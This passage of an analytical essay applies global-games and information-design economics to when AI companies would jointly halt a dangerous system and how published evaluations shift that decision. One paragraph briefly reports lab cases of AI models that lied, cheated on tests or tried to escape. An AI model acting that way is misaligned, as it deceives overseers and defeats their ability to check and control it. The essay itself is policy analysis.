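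When the true danger level is θ, operators with signals above 0.5 halt. If the signal errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the share of operators that halt is Φ((θ − 0.5)/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Danger level θ | Share halting, σ = 0.2 | Share halting, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 2% |
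| 0.45 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 60% | 84% |
| 0.6 | 69% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 84% | over 99.99% |

Suppose the danger starts at 0 and rises by 0.1 a month, and operators decide each month, based on a new signal, whether to halt. With the noisier signals, the share halting rises from 16 to 84 percent over four months. With the more accurate signals, the same rise takes one month, after four months in which almost nobody halts. A joint halt has been worthwhile the whole time. In this model, better evaluations remove the scattered early halts and shorten the transition, but they don't bring it forward.

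The percentages describe a very large group. In a small industry, the outcome close to the threshold depends partly on chance. With five operators, σ = 0.05 and θ = 0.45, there is a 42 percent chance that none halts and a 40 percent chance that exactly one does and loses 0.55.

### Waiting for others to show what they know

In the static model everyone decides once, at the same moment, but real operators can wait and watch. Economists have modeled waiting in investment, currency attacks and stock market bubbles. Those models have to be adapted to AI, so the numbers for operators here are illustrations rather than estimates.

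*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) isolates one reason to wait. Each player's payoff depends only on its own action and the true state, but its action reveals its private information, so each player wants the others to act first.

Suppose there is an even chance that the danger is real. An operator has a serious incident with probability 70 percent if it is real and 30 percent if it isn't. Halting is worth 0.4 if the danger is real and −0.6 if it isn't, and an operator cannot undo a halt. Each round of waiting reduces these values by a tenth. An operator that has had an incident is 70 percent sure the danger is real, so halting at once is worth 0.10 to it. Operators without an incident never halt.

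If one of two operators were sure to halt immediately after an incident, the other would do better to wait a round and watch, because waiting would be worth 0.13. But if both always waited, neither would learn anything and both would be worse off for the delay. In equilibrium, an operator that has had an incident halts immediately with probability 78 percent, which makes halting and waiting each worth 0.10. The chance to learn from each other therefore gains them nothing on average. Chamley and Gale find that, in general, delay uses up all the gains from learning.

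The effect is stronger in a large group. If there are a thousand operators and the danger is real, about 700 have had an incident, but on average fewer than one of them halts in the first round, and there is a 39 percent chance that none do. If nobody halts, the confidence of the operators that have had an incident falls from 70 to 58 percent, just below the 60 percent at which halting breaks even, and nobody ever halts. If enough early halts raise their confidence to about 94 percent, all the remaining operators that have had an incident halt in the same round. Chamley and Gale note that adding more players eventually just increases the number who delay, and that a period of little activity ends in either a surge or a collapse.

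The premise that incidents stay private until somebody acts on them carries over to AI, but other parts of the example fit less well. Its operators face no competitive penalty for halting, and such a penalty would give them another reason to wait. They also have only one piece of evidence each, whereas a real company continues to have incidents while it waits, and these can restart a stalled process. How long an operator waits may also be informative. In the investment model of Wagner (2018), how long one agent is willing to wait is a noisy signal to the others. By the same reasoning, two worried companies could each be reassured by seeing the other continue.

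### A long calm while evidence builds up

*Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994) examines how people act as evidence keeps arriving. At first they stick to their routines, and useful information stays private. Eventually some people's private information passes a threshold and they change course. This reveals their information to everyone else, who then respond. The paper applies this to industry investment and sketches applications to bank runs and political upheavals.

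A simple example shows why there may be no halts at all at first. A hundred operators each run one safety test a month. The test gives a bad result 70 percent of the time if the danger is real and 30 percent of the time if it isn't. Each operator initially thinks the danger is 10 percent likely and, because stopping is disruptive, halts only once it is 75 percent sure. One bad result raises its estimate to 21 percent, three in a row to 59 percent, and four in a row to 77 percent.

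So nobody halts for three months whether or not the danger is real, which means the absence of halts is no evidence either way. In the fourth month, about 24 operators have had four bad results in a row if the danger is real, compared with about one if it isn't. When 24 stop at once, the others can infer that the danger is real and stop too. If they had pooled their results, they could have known after the first month, because about 70 of the hundred tests would have come back bad, compared with about 30 if there were no danger.

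AI companies have routines of this sort in their training schedules, product launches and customer contracts, all of which make carrying on the default. The sudden revelation depends on the number of operators, though. With only five, there is a 25 percent chance that none has four bad results in a row even when the danger is real, in which case the calm would last into a fifth month.

### When the option to wait helps

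*Coordination and delay in global games* (Dasgupta, 2007) gives a reason to doubt that operators should have to decide immediately. Players in its model can act early or wait, and those who wait get better information but a lower payoff. The working paper *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (2001) gives explicit formulas for a version in which late movers see roughly how many moved early.

Restated for operators, a joint halt succeeds if the share that has halted by the second date is at least 1 − θ, so a graver danger requires fewer halts. An operator that halts loses s if the joint halt fails. If it succeeds, an operator gains 1 − s by having halted early and 1 − s − k by having halted late, so k is the cost of delay. When all must decide at the first date and the noise is small, they halt above θ = s. When they can choose their date, the threshold becomes

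s² / ((s + k)(1 − k)),

which is lower for every possible k. With s = 0.3, it falls from 0.3 to 0.25 if k is 0.1, and to 0.21 if k is 0.35.

The operators with the strongest evidence halt first. The rest see how many have halted and join if the halt looks likely to succeed, including some that would not have risked halting at the first date. Few halt first if they lose very little by waiting, and few join later if they lose a great deal, so the threshold is lowest when the loss is moderate. The benefit depends on operators choosing for themselves when to act. If a regulator assigned half of them to each date, with k = 0.35, the threshold would rise to 0.38, because an early halt would no longer show which operators had the most alarming evidence.

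This result depends on two conditions that AI companies may not meet. First, in Dasgupta's model, early movers get a higher payoff than late movers if the action succeeds. An AI operator that stops first, however, bears the full competitive disadvantage until others join it, so there would have to be some reward for halting early that outweighs this. Second, the model has so many players that even a tiny share moving early is informative, so nobody has to take a risk to produce information for the rest. With only five companies, each halt would provide much of the evidence, and each company would be tempted to let another provide it.

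### After an attempt that fails

A joint halt might also start but collapse because too few operators join. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2007), in *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change*, study players who can repeatedly attack a currency peg or a government. An attack succeeds if the share of players joining it reaches a critical level that none of them knows exactly. In every period, players receive new private signals of this level and can see whether the regime is still standing, but not how many players joined earlier attacks.

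In the AI version, the regime is the race. Suppose the race ends, perhaps because governments step in, once a share R of the operators has halted. If R is above 1, the race would continue even if every operator halted. An operator that halts gains 0.5 if the race ends that month and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. Operators initially expect R to be about 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and each month every operator gets a new signal of R whose error also has a standard deviation of 1.

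With these numbers, the paper's equations have a single equilibrium in the first month, in which the race ends if R is below about 0.22. If R is actually 0.3, about 19 percent of operators halt, which is too few to end the race, and they start up again.

After the failed attempt, all the operators know that R is above 0.22. Before it, an operator with an extreme signal could think that the race was about to end by itself, and would have halted whatever the others did. No operator can think so now, so the dominance region that started the chain of reasoning has disappeared, and "nobody halts" is an equilibrium in every later month. For the next four years it is the only threshold equilibrium. In month 49, the operators' private evidence becomes accurate enough to outweigh what they learned from the failure, and a second wave is possible. As many as 74 percent of them could then halt together,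 although R has been 0.3 all along, but they could also continue not to halt.

Angeletos and colleagues call periods when no attack can happen "tranquility" and periods when one can happen "distress". A small change in information can move players from one to the other. The strength of the regime may predict whether it survives, but not when the attacks come. If players start out thinking the regime is weak, no further attack follows a failed one. Only a failed attack reassures them in this way, because they learn nothing about R from months when nobody attacks.

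A failed halt could discourage AI operators for the same reason, and it might even make them less worried about the technology. If R is lower when the danger is greater, a failed halt is evidence that the danger is moderate, and operators would be right to worry less.

Two of the basic model's assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that players can't see the size of past attacks. An AI company's halt would be news, so its rivals would have some idea of how many had stopped. In an extension where players get noisy signals of the size of past attacks, a new attack can follow a failed one immediately and build on it. The second assumption is that the regime's strength stays constant, while AI systems change from month to month. When Angeletos and colleagues add visible shocks, a bad enough shock makes an attack inevitable. A disaster that made it plainly unsafe to keep running an AI system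 could make a halt inevitable in the same way.

### Finding out one after another

Operators could all be certain of the danger and still delay, if they discovered it at different times. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, use this idea to explain why professional traders hold shares they know to be overpriced. Prices start to rise above true values on a date no trader knows. Traders notice one after another, and none knows whether they noticed early or late. The price collapses once a certain share of them have sold, and until then each earns more by staying in. A trader sells when the chance of a crash in the next moment, multiplied by the loss it would bring, equals the extra growth from staying.

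The same calculation can describe operators of a system that becomes dangerous at an unknown date, with about a 2 percent chance of this happening each month. Operators discover the danger at a steady rate over the following year, and a general halt comes once half of them have stopped. Until then, a running operator's business grows 10 percent a month faster than a halted one's. Operators that stop before the general halt keep their gains, but those still running when it comes lose all their extra growth since the danger began.

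If discovery is spread over twelve months, half of the operators know of the danger after six. Each runs for another 2.3 months after finding out, so the general halt comes after 8.3 months. If discovery is spread over eighteen months, each runs for another 8.4 months after finding out, and the halt comes after more than seventeen. If it is spread over two years, the operators never halt on their own, and the race lasts until something outside ends it. When discoveries are more spread out, each operator thinks the others are less likely to stop in the next few weeks, so it feels safer carrying on.

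Levin's lecture notes on the model (2006) explain why the danger never becomes common knowledge, however long the actors wait. If discovery takes a year, everyone knows of the danger after one year, and everyone knows that everyone knows after two. Each further layer takes another year, and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers.

AI companies would probably discover a danger at different times, since they have different incidents and run different tests, but their incentives differ from the traders'. Each trader wants to sell just before everyone else, and only some can sell at the high price. Abreu and Brunnermeier say that the global-games approach does not apply to their model, partly because of this competition. If the starting date were common knowledge, their traders would all sell at once, while AI operators would still face two equilibria. Operators have a reason to stop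 early only if the general halt hurts those still running, for example through lawsuits or emergency regulation. Without such a threat, they would have less reason to hurry than the traders, who already wait too long.

Two hedge funds faced the traders' problem during the internet bubble. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew that technology stocks were overpriced but expected the boom to last longer. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, and he resigned after heavy losses. The Tiger fund's fate was close to that of an operator that halts alone. It refused to buy the same stocks, could not match the returns of funds that did, and closed.

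Suppose, in this model, that a news event prompts every trader who knows about the bubble to sell, but the price does not crash. The traders learn that fewer of them knew than they had thought, and even those who had sold before the event buy back in. After a failed joint halt, companies that had stopped their AI systems earlier on their own might likewise restart them.

### A late halt or a panic?

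An outside observer might not be able to tell whether a sudden halt is overdue, with θ above 0 for some time, or a panic, with θ below 0.

Panics are very rare in the static model. With σ = 0.2, only 0.6 percent of operators halt at θ = 0, because the threshold that makes them halt late also protects them from false alarms. This protection depends on their errors being independent. If they all relied on a faulty test that added 0.7 to every signal, 84 percent would halt at θ = 0.

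Mistakes can also spread from one operator to the next. Suppose five operators run the monthly tests. One that has had three bad results out of four is 38 percent sure of the danger and keeps running. If it then sees one of the other four halt, its estimate rises to 89 percent and it halts too. The first halt may have been the result of a run of bad luck, but the remaining three operators now see two halts. *Coordination and Social Learning*, a study of repeated attempts to overthrow a regime, finds that players overreact to what they learn from one another because they also want to act together.

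A panic can cause a halt only if it changes what operators believe about the danger as well as what they expect of each other, because no operator halts while it believes θ is negative. When players in Chamley and Gale's model lose almost nothing by waiting, they hold back until they are almost sure, so they hardly ever act on a false alarm, though they may still fail to act when they should.

Operators that halted in a panic may find it hard to discover this afterwards, because systems that are switched off cause no new incidents. The best evidence would be their records from before the halt. If the halt was overdue, the records should show that many operators had their own warnings long before anyone stopped, like the 70 of the hundred operators that had a bad result in the first month. If it was a panic, the records would more likely show a few alarming results at the companies that stopped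 first, and little at the others except the news that their rivals had stopped.

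## How does a public disclosure move the threshold?

If operators had published their bad results as they came in, each would have learned more about the danger and known that all the others had learned it too. When an operator would be worse off halting alone, knowing what the others know can change its decision more than the evidence itself does.

### Smoke and fire alarms

An informal version of this idea has been part of the AI debate since 2017, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a campaigner on AI risk, argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. *Beyond fire alarms* (Grace, 2021), a reply to Yudkowsky, recounts that he drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Students who were alone reacted 75 percent of the time,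 but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference reacted only 10 percent of the time.

Yudkowsky said people can ignore smoke because nobody wants to look frightened and everyone takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, he argued, but once it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and that nobody will look foolish for leaving. He expected no such alarm for AGI, because people would always be able to dispute the signs. The situation he described matches the payoff model, except that he was concerned with the arrival of AGI rather than a fault in a running system, and acting alone risked embarrassment rather than lost customers.

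Grace doubts that even real fire alarms create common knowledge. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm rang as well, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed in their seats. Since people sometimes ignore alarms, someone who hears one can't be sure that others take it seriously. She thinks alarms mostly help by waking people up, giving them a reason to cite other than their own fear, and bringing in an authority that makes them leave. In her view, concern about AI can grow gradually as evidence builds and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking first.

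A reader commenting on the forum copy of *Beyond fire alarms* objected that people rarely coordinate well ahead of a danger unless something creates common knowledge, and cited COVID-19, the Challenger disaster and Chernobyl. In all three cases people acted too late, but the examples don't show that a lack of common knowledge was the reason.

Yudkowsky later co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *Will there be warning shots?* (August 2025) lists AI models that lied, cheated on tests or tried to escape in laboratory settings, and describes the world's response as "a collective shrug". It argues that developers have reasons to play down worrying evidence, so experts will never agree on what any single observation means. It adds that even a disaster might not settle the disagreement, because companies could blame the system for not being intelligent enough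 and promise a smarter one.

An incident that every operator sees is still partly a private signal if they interpret it differently. It is a public signal, in the economists' sense, only to the extent that they all interpret it the same way and know that they do.

### Adding a published figure to the model

In their survey of global games, Morris and Shin add a public signal to the game in which the competitive penalty c is 1. Suppose a government institute tests the leading AI systems and publishes an estimate of the danger level, y, which equals the true danger θ plus an error. Each operator also has its own private signal, x.

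A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. If the published figure has precision α and each private signal has precision β, an operator's best estimate of the danger is an average weighted by precision:

(αy + βx) / (α + β).

Suppose every operator halts when its estimate is above a threshold ρ (rho). An operator whose estimate is exactly ρ must be indifferent between halting and running. Its expected gain from halting is ρ, and its expected loss is the fraction of other operators that keep running, so ρ must equal the probability that any given other operator keeps running.

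To work out that probability, the operator has to guess the rival's private signal. Its best guess is ρ, with a variance of 1/(α + β) + 1/β, because it is unsure about both the true danger and the rival's error. But the rival will average its signal with y, so it halts only if its signal is above ρ + (α/β)(ρ − y). Dividing the gap between this cutoff and ρ by the standard deviation gives the condition

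ρ = Φ(√γ(ρ − y)), where γ = α²(α + β) / (β(α + 2β)).

As before, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the published figure carries almost no information, α and γ are close to zero and ρ is 0.5, the threshold without any public signal. Otherwise, an operator at the threshold no longer thinks a rival is equally likely to be more or less worried than it is. When y is below ρ, the figure lowers everyone's estimate, and a rival is more likely than not to keep running.

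The number of solutions depends on γ. The right-hand side rises with ρ, with a maximum slope of √(γ/2π). If γ is at most 2π (about 6.28), the slope never exceeds 1, so each y has exactly one solution. If γ is larger, some values of y have several solutions.

Suppose the private signals have a standard error of 0.2 and the published figure has one of 0.5, so β is 25 and α is 4. Then γ is about 0.34, well below the limit. The next table compares two values of the private signal an operator needs. The first is the value in equilibrium, and the second is the value if the operator treated the figure only as evidence about the danger and kept assuming that half of the others would halt.

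| Published figure y | Private signal needed to halt | If the figure counts only as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

When the published figure rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the halting threshold falls by 0.31, about three times as much as the evidence alone would justify. Morris and Shin call this ratio the publicity multiplier. The multiplier increases as γ approaches 2π. If the institute reduced its standard error from 0.5 to 0.29, the multiplier for figures near 0.5 would be almost ten.

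Yudkowsky's claim that an alarm can be weaker evidence than smoke and still move more people therefore holds in this model. Suppose the published figure has a precision of 8, less than a third of the precision of an operator's own signal. Near the middle of the range, a rise of 0.1 in the figure raises an operator's willingness to halt as much as a rise of about 0.15 in its own signal. Grace's picture of gradual change also fits, because the threshold moves smoothly as long as γ stays below 2π. Only the published figure has to be common knowledge, and operators may still disagree about the danger.

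Morris and Shin cite some indirect evidence that publicity has a value of its own. Michael Chwe found that advertisers pay more per viewer to reach very large audiences, such as the Super Bowl's, mainly for products that people want partly because others use them. Chwe's examples include the Apple Macintosh and beer, while audience size should matter less for batteries. But this evidence concerns shoppers, and a company deciding whether to switch off its main product has far more to lose.

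### When a reassuring figure suppresses a justified alarm

The multiplier works in both directions. Suppose the true danger is 0.55 and operators' private evidence has a standard error of only 0.05. With no published figure, the threshold is 0.5 and 84 percent of operators halt.

Now the institute publishes a figure of 0.3. Its standard error is 0.2, so an error this large is not unusual. Operators give the figure only about 6 percent of the weight in their estimates, and if it affected only those estimates, the halting threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.51. In equilibrium, however, the threshold rises to 0.63, and only 6 percent of operators halt.

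An operator with a signal of 0.63 lowers its estimate of the danger only slightly, to about 0.61, and expects its rivals' signals to be around 0.61 too. Because the operators' signals are close together, this small gap is enough to make it think there is now a 61 percent chance that a given rival is below the threshold. Each operator then holds back because it expects the others to, although about 77 percent of them still estimate that the danger is above 0.5.

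Better private evidence does not always remove this effect. Morris and Shin show that it can persist even as private and public signals both become almost perfectly accurate, if the published figure improves fast enough. In that limit, operators ignore the figure when they estimate the danger but still use it to predict what the others will do.

An honest all-clear from a respected institute could prevent a halt that the companies' own evidence supports. A company might also publish reassuring results to deceive its rivals, though they might not believe the results.

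### A precise but ambiguous figure

Suppose the published figure and each operator's private signal both have a standard error of 0.2. Then α and β are both 25, and γ is about 16.7, far above the limit. If the institute publishes a figure of 0.5, the equation has three solutions.

| Estimate above which operators halt (ρ) | Private signal needed | Outcome when the true danger is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
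| 0.03 | −0.45 | Practically all halt |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | Half halt |
| 0.97 | 1.45 | Practically none halt |

The middle equilibrium is unstable. If operators expect the others to use a slightly lower threshold, each prefers one that is lower still, and expecting a slightly higher threshold likewise leads each to prefer an even higher one. As a result, either everyone or nobody is likely to halt, and neither the danger nor the published figure determines which. Before the disclosure, private noise had prevented this indeterminacy.

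More than one threshold is possible again because all the operators now share an accurate public signal. An operator with a private signal of 1 averages it with the public signal of 0.5 and estimates the danger at 0.75. It also knows that a typical rival has probably seen a lower private signal and is averaging that with 0.5 too. The operator can be confident that its rivals will halt if everybody expects a low threshold, and that they won't if everybody expects a high one.

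With these numbers, there are several thresholds only when y is between about 0.40 and 0.60. At 0.39 there is a single threshold, and an operator halts only if its private signal is above about 1.6. At 0.61 there is also a single threshold, but it is only about −0.6. Near the middle, a small revision to the institute's figure could therefore take the industry from almost certain inaction to an almost certain halt, and the outcome is unpredictable for figures in between.

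Larger competitive penalties make several thresholds more likely. For a penalty of c, the condition for a single threshold becomes γ ≤ 2π/c². Even the rough published figure in the first example, with a standard error of 0.5, would allow several thresholds if c rose above about 4.3.

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2004) reviews a related model in which an attack on a currency is profitable only if enough speculators join it. The equilibrium is unique if the standard error of the private signals is at most √(2π) times the variance of the public signal's error. The results of the two examples also hold under this rule, since the private error of 0.2 is well within the limit of 0.63 for the rough figure but exceeds the limit of 0.10 for the precise one.

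### Two meanings of transparency

In *Public Information, Private Information and the Multiplicity of Equilibrium* (2000), the economist Christian Hellwig argued that a little noise is not always enough to produce a single threshold. If common knowledge is treated as the limit of ever more accurate signals, multiple equilibria can survive as long as some public information is valuable.

The published version, Hellwig (2002), shows that the variance of the public signal must shrink more than half as fast as the variance of the private signals. This follows from the formula for γ, which is roughly α²/(2β) when private signals are much more accurate than the public one. A tenfold increase in public precision therefore cancels out a hundredfold increase in private precision. If operators' own errors were as small as 0.01, a published figure with an error of 0.05 would be enough to bring back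 several thresholds.

Heinemann and Illing use "transparency" in a different sense. In their model of currency attacks, a more transparent government reduces the noise in each speculator's private signal but doesn't publish a figure that all of them see. In an example where the state of the economy and the signals are uniformly distributed, this makes attacks less likely. An opaque policy can even cause an attack when the economy is so sound that a fully informed speculator would never take part.

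The distinction between private and public information applies to halting too, but their result about the likelihood of attacks does not carry over directly, because with a flat prior and no public signal the halting threshold stays at c/2 however accurate the private signals are. If every AI company let its rivals test its systems, each rival would form its own judgment, so β would rise and operators would rely less on any shared figure. If a single institute ran the same tests and published one score, α would rise instead. In the ambiguous example, reducing the private errors from 0.2 to about 0.13 would be enough to restore a single threshold, while making the published figure more accurate would widen the range of values that allow several thresholds.

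More testing can therefore make operators' behavior more or less predictable, depending on whether they see the results separately or together. Predictable behavior is not necessarily good, because operators that share a single threshold halt late. With several equilibria, they might halt together sooner.

### Signals from prices and from other operators

So far the public signal has come from outside, and its accuracy has not depended on what operators know. But many real public signals come from people's own actions. Angeletos and Werning give the example of Argentina before its 2001–2002 crisis, when bank deposits and the forward price of the peso deteriorated steadily. The news media reported both, and people followed them closely when making their own financial decisions.

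In Angeletos and Werning's model, people trade a financial asset before they decide whether to attack. Each trader has private information about the state of the economy, and the asset's price combines all of their information, with some noise. When traders' private information becomes more accurate, they trade on it more confidently, so the price, which is a public signal, also becomes more accurate.

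In the usual case, where the public signal has fixed accuracy, sufficiently good private information always leads to one equilibrium, but when the public signal is a price, such information leads to several. Even when there is only one equilibrium, better private information makes the outcome more sensitive to random shocks in the market.

They find the same pattern in a version without a market, in which people see a noisy signal of how many others are attacking. In the AI case, operators would see a rough running count of halts while they decide. When private signals are accurate, a small change in the danger moves many operators across the threshold at once, so the count becomes a better measure of the danger. Suppose the count is just noisy enough to measure θ as accurately as one private signal does. Then α always equals β, and γ is two-thirds of β. Several outcomes become possible once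 the private errors fall below about 0.33. The same danger and noise could then produce a high count that encourages more halts or a low count that discourages them.

This affects whether companies could solve the problem just by improving their evaluations, because better evaluations would make each company's choices more informative to the others, even if it published nothing. It is less clear how far this applies to a handful of companies, since the number that have paused stays at zero until one takes the risk of going first. Until then, signals of this kind would have to come from elsewhere, such as AI companies' share prices or betting markets on a pause.

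### Can publishing do harm?

Morris and Shin (2002) showed in *Social Value of Public Information* that publishing accurate but imperfect information can leave people worse off. Their model is based on John Maynard Keynes's comparison of investing to a beauty contest in which the judges try to guess one another's choices. Each player chooses a number and wants it to be close to both the true state and the numbers that others choose. The second goal has a weight of r, between 0 and 1.

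The gains from guessing others well are zero-sum, so they cancel out across the group. Only the distance between people's actions and the true state matters for welfare. An AI version might have each operator choosing how much to slow down, with one eye on the danger and the other on its competitors. In equilibrium, a player chooses

(αy + (1 − r)βx) / (α + (1 − r)β).

This is the ordinary weighted average except that the private signal counts for less. Suppose r is 0.75 and the published figure is one-eighth as precise as a private signal. The ordinary average would give the figure a ninth of the weight, but players give it a third. Everyone shares the error in the figure, so it doesn't cancel out across the group as private errors tend to. The average squared distance from the true state is then a third larger than it would be without the figure.

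Morris and Shin's examples come from economic statistics. Australia, for instance, switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials felt noise in the monthly ones was making financial markets too volatile. The players in the model are rational, but they overreact because each correctly expects the others to pay attention to the same figure.

In a comment on the article, Svensson (2006) argued that its result favors transparency. A small increase in public precision does harm only if players care more about matching one another than about matching the true state, and α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is never more than one-eighth. When the published figure is as precise as a private signal, people are always better off having it. In the example with r at 0.75, publishing a figure of equal precision cuts the average squared error by about a third. Svensson thought it very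 unlikely that a central bank, with all its staff and data, would know so much less about the economy than a single trader.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted these conclusions but gave two reasons for caution. First, if r is close to 1, publishing a figure is better than silence only if the figure is almost as precise as a private signal. Second, the errors in the published figure and the private signals may be related. In their example, an agency can publish either a more accurate figure that shares some of the private signals' mistake or a less accurate one that is independent of them. The average squared error is 0.39 with the more accurate figure and 0.35 with the independent one. The more accurate figure combines two sources, one of which contains the shared mistake. Svensson preferred a case in which that source contains only half as much of the mistake, which reduces the average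 squared error with the more accurate figure to 0.20 and makes it clearly better.

James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against publishing is considerably stronger when the central bank can also act on its information directly. The *American Economic Review* published their article as Lawler and James (2011). A government that could order halts itself would be in a similar position, since it could use what it knew without announcing it.

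Svensson's main practical argument is weaker for AI than for central banking. A figure that is one-eighth as precise has errors almost three times as large, and an outside institute with a few weeks of limited access to a model could easily be that much less accurate than the company that built it. But the institute may know more than the company about everyone else's systems, and the danger that matters to an operator may come from those systems.

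A more basic reason not to apply the beauty-contest result directly to halting is that society gains nothing in that model when people match one another, whereas each halt in the halting game reduces the penalty for the others that halt. Suppose the true danger is 0.4 and the signals are those of the first example, with errors of 0.2 for operators and 0.5 for the institute.

| Published figure | Share halting | Average payoff per operator |
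|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | −0.09 |
| 0.2 (too low) | 10% | −0.05 |
| 0.8 (too high) | 60% | 0.00 |

Both mistaken figures leave operators slightly better off than publishing no figure, because fewer operators bear most of the penalty for a halt that the majority has not joined. The figure that overstates the danger helps them more because it moves the group towards a joint halt, which would give each operator a payoff of 0.4. These payoffs exclude everyone outside the companies. If the public also gains from each halt, the figure that understates the danger may be worse than no figure.

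Exaggeration becomes harmful when θ is below 0, because a halt would then be a waste. With the more precise institute, a figure of 0.61 would lead nearly every operator to halt even if the true danger were −0.05. Such an error would be more than three times the institute's standard error, so it should be very rare if the institute has judged its own accuracy correctly.

Morris and Shin also describe a slower harm. When people give less weight to their own information, they have less reason to gather it. A company that expects its rivals to follow the institute's figure gains less from running its own expensive tests, because the results will seldom change what it does. If the institute depends on the companies' tests and incident reports, as an outside body with limited access probably would, its figure could become less accurate as everyone comes to rely on it.

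## What should be disclosed about incidents and evaluations, and when?

Besides publishing its figure or staying silent, a public body that tests AI systems can decide beforehand what to reveal in each case, such as only a pass or fail, and when. Economists call this choice information design. They usually assume that the body is honest and that everyone knows its rule before the body looks at the evidence, so people can work out what each announcement means.

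Much of this research concerns bank runs and stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether banks would survive a severe recession. The regulator in these models mostly wants to prevent a run, whereas an AI regulator would want to bring about a warranted halt as well as prevent a panic. Results about preventing runs therefore have to be reversed to apply to warranted halts, and some of them work badly when reversed.

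### A pass/fail test

Itay Goldstein and Chong Huang's *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (2016) studies a policymaker who wants a regime, such as a currency peg, to survive. The policymaker chooses a cutoff in advance and reveals only whether the regime's strength is above it. When a regime passes, everyone learns that it isn't among the weakest, and knows that everyone else has learned this too. People whose private signals suggest the regime is weak then expect fewer others to attack. If the policymaker chooses the cutoff well, nobody attacks a regime that passes, including some regimes that would otherwise have fallen.

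For AI, the useful test result is a fail. Suppose the competitive penalty c is 1 and operators' private signals have a standard error of 0.05. Without a test, operators halt when their signals exceed 0.5. Suppose an institute then measures the danger level θ exactly and announces a fail whenever θ is above 0.3.

After a fail result, every operator knows that it would gain at least 0.3 from a universal halt. An operator that expects all the others to halt therefore halts too, even if its own signal was only 0.2. This makes a universal halt an equilibrium, which it was not before the result.

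But the old threshold of 0.5 is still an equilibrium too. If an operator with a signal of 0.45 expects its rivals to halt only above 0.5, it sees a 24 percent chance that any given rival will halt, so it would expect to lose 0.31 by halting itself. The fail hardly changes this calculation, because the operator already thought a danger level below 0.3 very unlikely.

The institute therefore has to attach an instruction to the grade, for example that after a fail all operators switch off the systems in question by a certain hour. Each operator then knows what the others have been told to do, though it learns nothing more about the danger. If the operators expect one another to comply, none gains by disobeying. Some trust is still necessary, because an operator that puts the danger at 0.45 will comply only if it expects at least 55 percent of the others to do so.

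A stricter cutoff can remove the need for this trust. If the institute announces a fail only when θ is above 0.39, the only remaining equilibrium is for every operator to halt. An operator with a signal of 0.45 learns from the announcement that the true danger cannot be far below its own estimate. If all operators used 0.45 as their threshold, this operator would expect about 56 percent of the others to halt instead of 50, and would gain 0.02 by halting instead of losing 0.05. The chain of reasoning that begins with operators whose signals are above 1 therefore no longer stops at 0.5, but continues until everyone halts.

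The next table shows how many operators halt when the true danger is 0.45.

| What the institute announces | Fewest that halt in equilibrium | Most that halt in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 16% |
| "θ is above 0.3" | 16% | All |
| "θ is above 0.39" | All | All |
| "θ is 0.45" | None | All |

Disclosing the exact figure does worst in the left-hand column because it makes θ common knowledge and brings back the equilibrium in which nobody halts. This would be true even at a danger level of 0.6, where nearly all operators would have halted on their private evidence alone.

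Nicolas Inostroza and Alessandro Pavan's *Adversarial Coordination and Public Information Design* reaches a similar conclusion in a much more general model. The designer does not trust people to choose the equilibrium it prefers, so it judges each disclosure rule by the worst outcome that could follow. The best rule leads everyone to take the same action without revealing the exact state. Under some conditions, this rule is a simple pass/fail test. Under others, it has no single cutoff and may give a stronger case a worse grade than a weaker one, which an AI institute could hardly defend in public.

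The test cutoff that works without trust depends on how accurate the operators' own evidence is. With private errors of 0.2, a cutoff of about 0.17 is enough for a fail to make a universal halt the only equilibrium. With errors of 0.01, the cutoff has to be about 0.48, barely below the threshold operators would use without any test. So a test helps most when operators know little about the danger themselves.

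An institute could also use three grades. The lowest would mean that θ is below 0 and would prevent panics like the one a faulty shared test could cause. The highest would mean that θ is above 0.39 and would be enough by itself to cause a halt. With the middle grade, the institute could only issue its instruction and hope that operators trusted one another to follow it.

All of this assumes that the institute measures θ without error. If the institute can be wrong, an operator with a very low signal may suspect a mistake and keep running its AI, and its rivals have to take that possibility into account.

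### When to speak

Matthieu Bouvard, Pierre Chaigneau and Adolfo de Motta's *Transparency in the Financial System* (2015) gives a reason to disclose more in bad times than in good ones. Suppose creditors stay with a bank if they estimate its quality at 50 or more. In normal times, half the banks score 80 and half score 40. Creditors who can't tell them apart assume 60 and stay with all of them, so publishing the scores would only start runs on the weak half. In a crisis, the scores fall to 60 and 20, for an average of 40, so creditors run on every bank unless the scores are published, in which case they stay with the strong half.

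The regulator in the paper knows before the public does whether times are bad. If it discloses only in a crisis, the public will treat disclosure itself as bad news, which tempts the regulator to keep quiet when a crisis comes. The paper finds that this can leave the system too opaque and make a general crisis more likely. An AI institute that published only when worried would also cause alarm by publishing, but some extra alarm would help operators who halt too late. The institute would still be tempted to keep quiet if it feared being blamed for a panic. A fixed publication calendar would remove much of its discretion.

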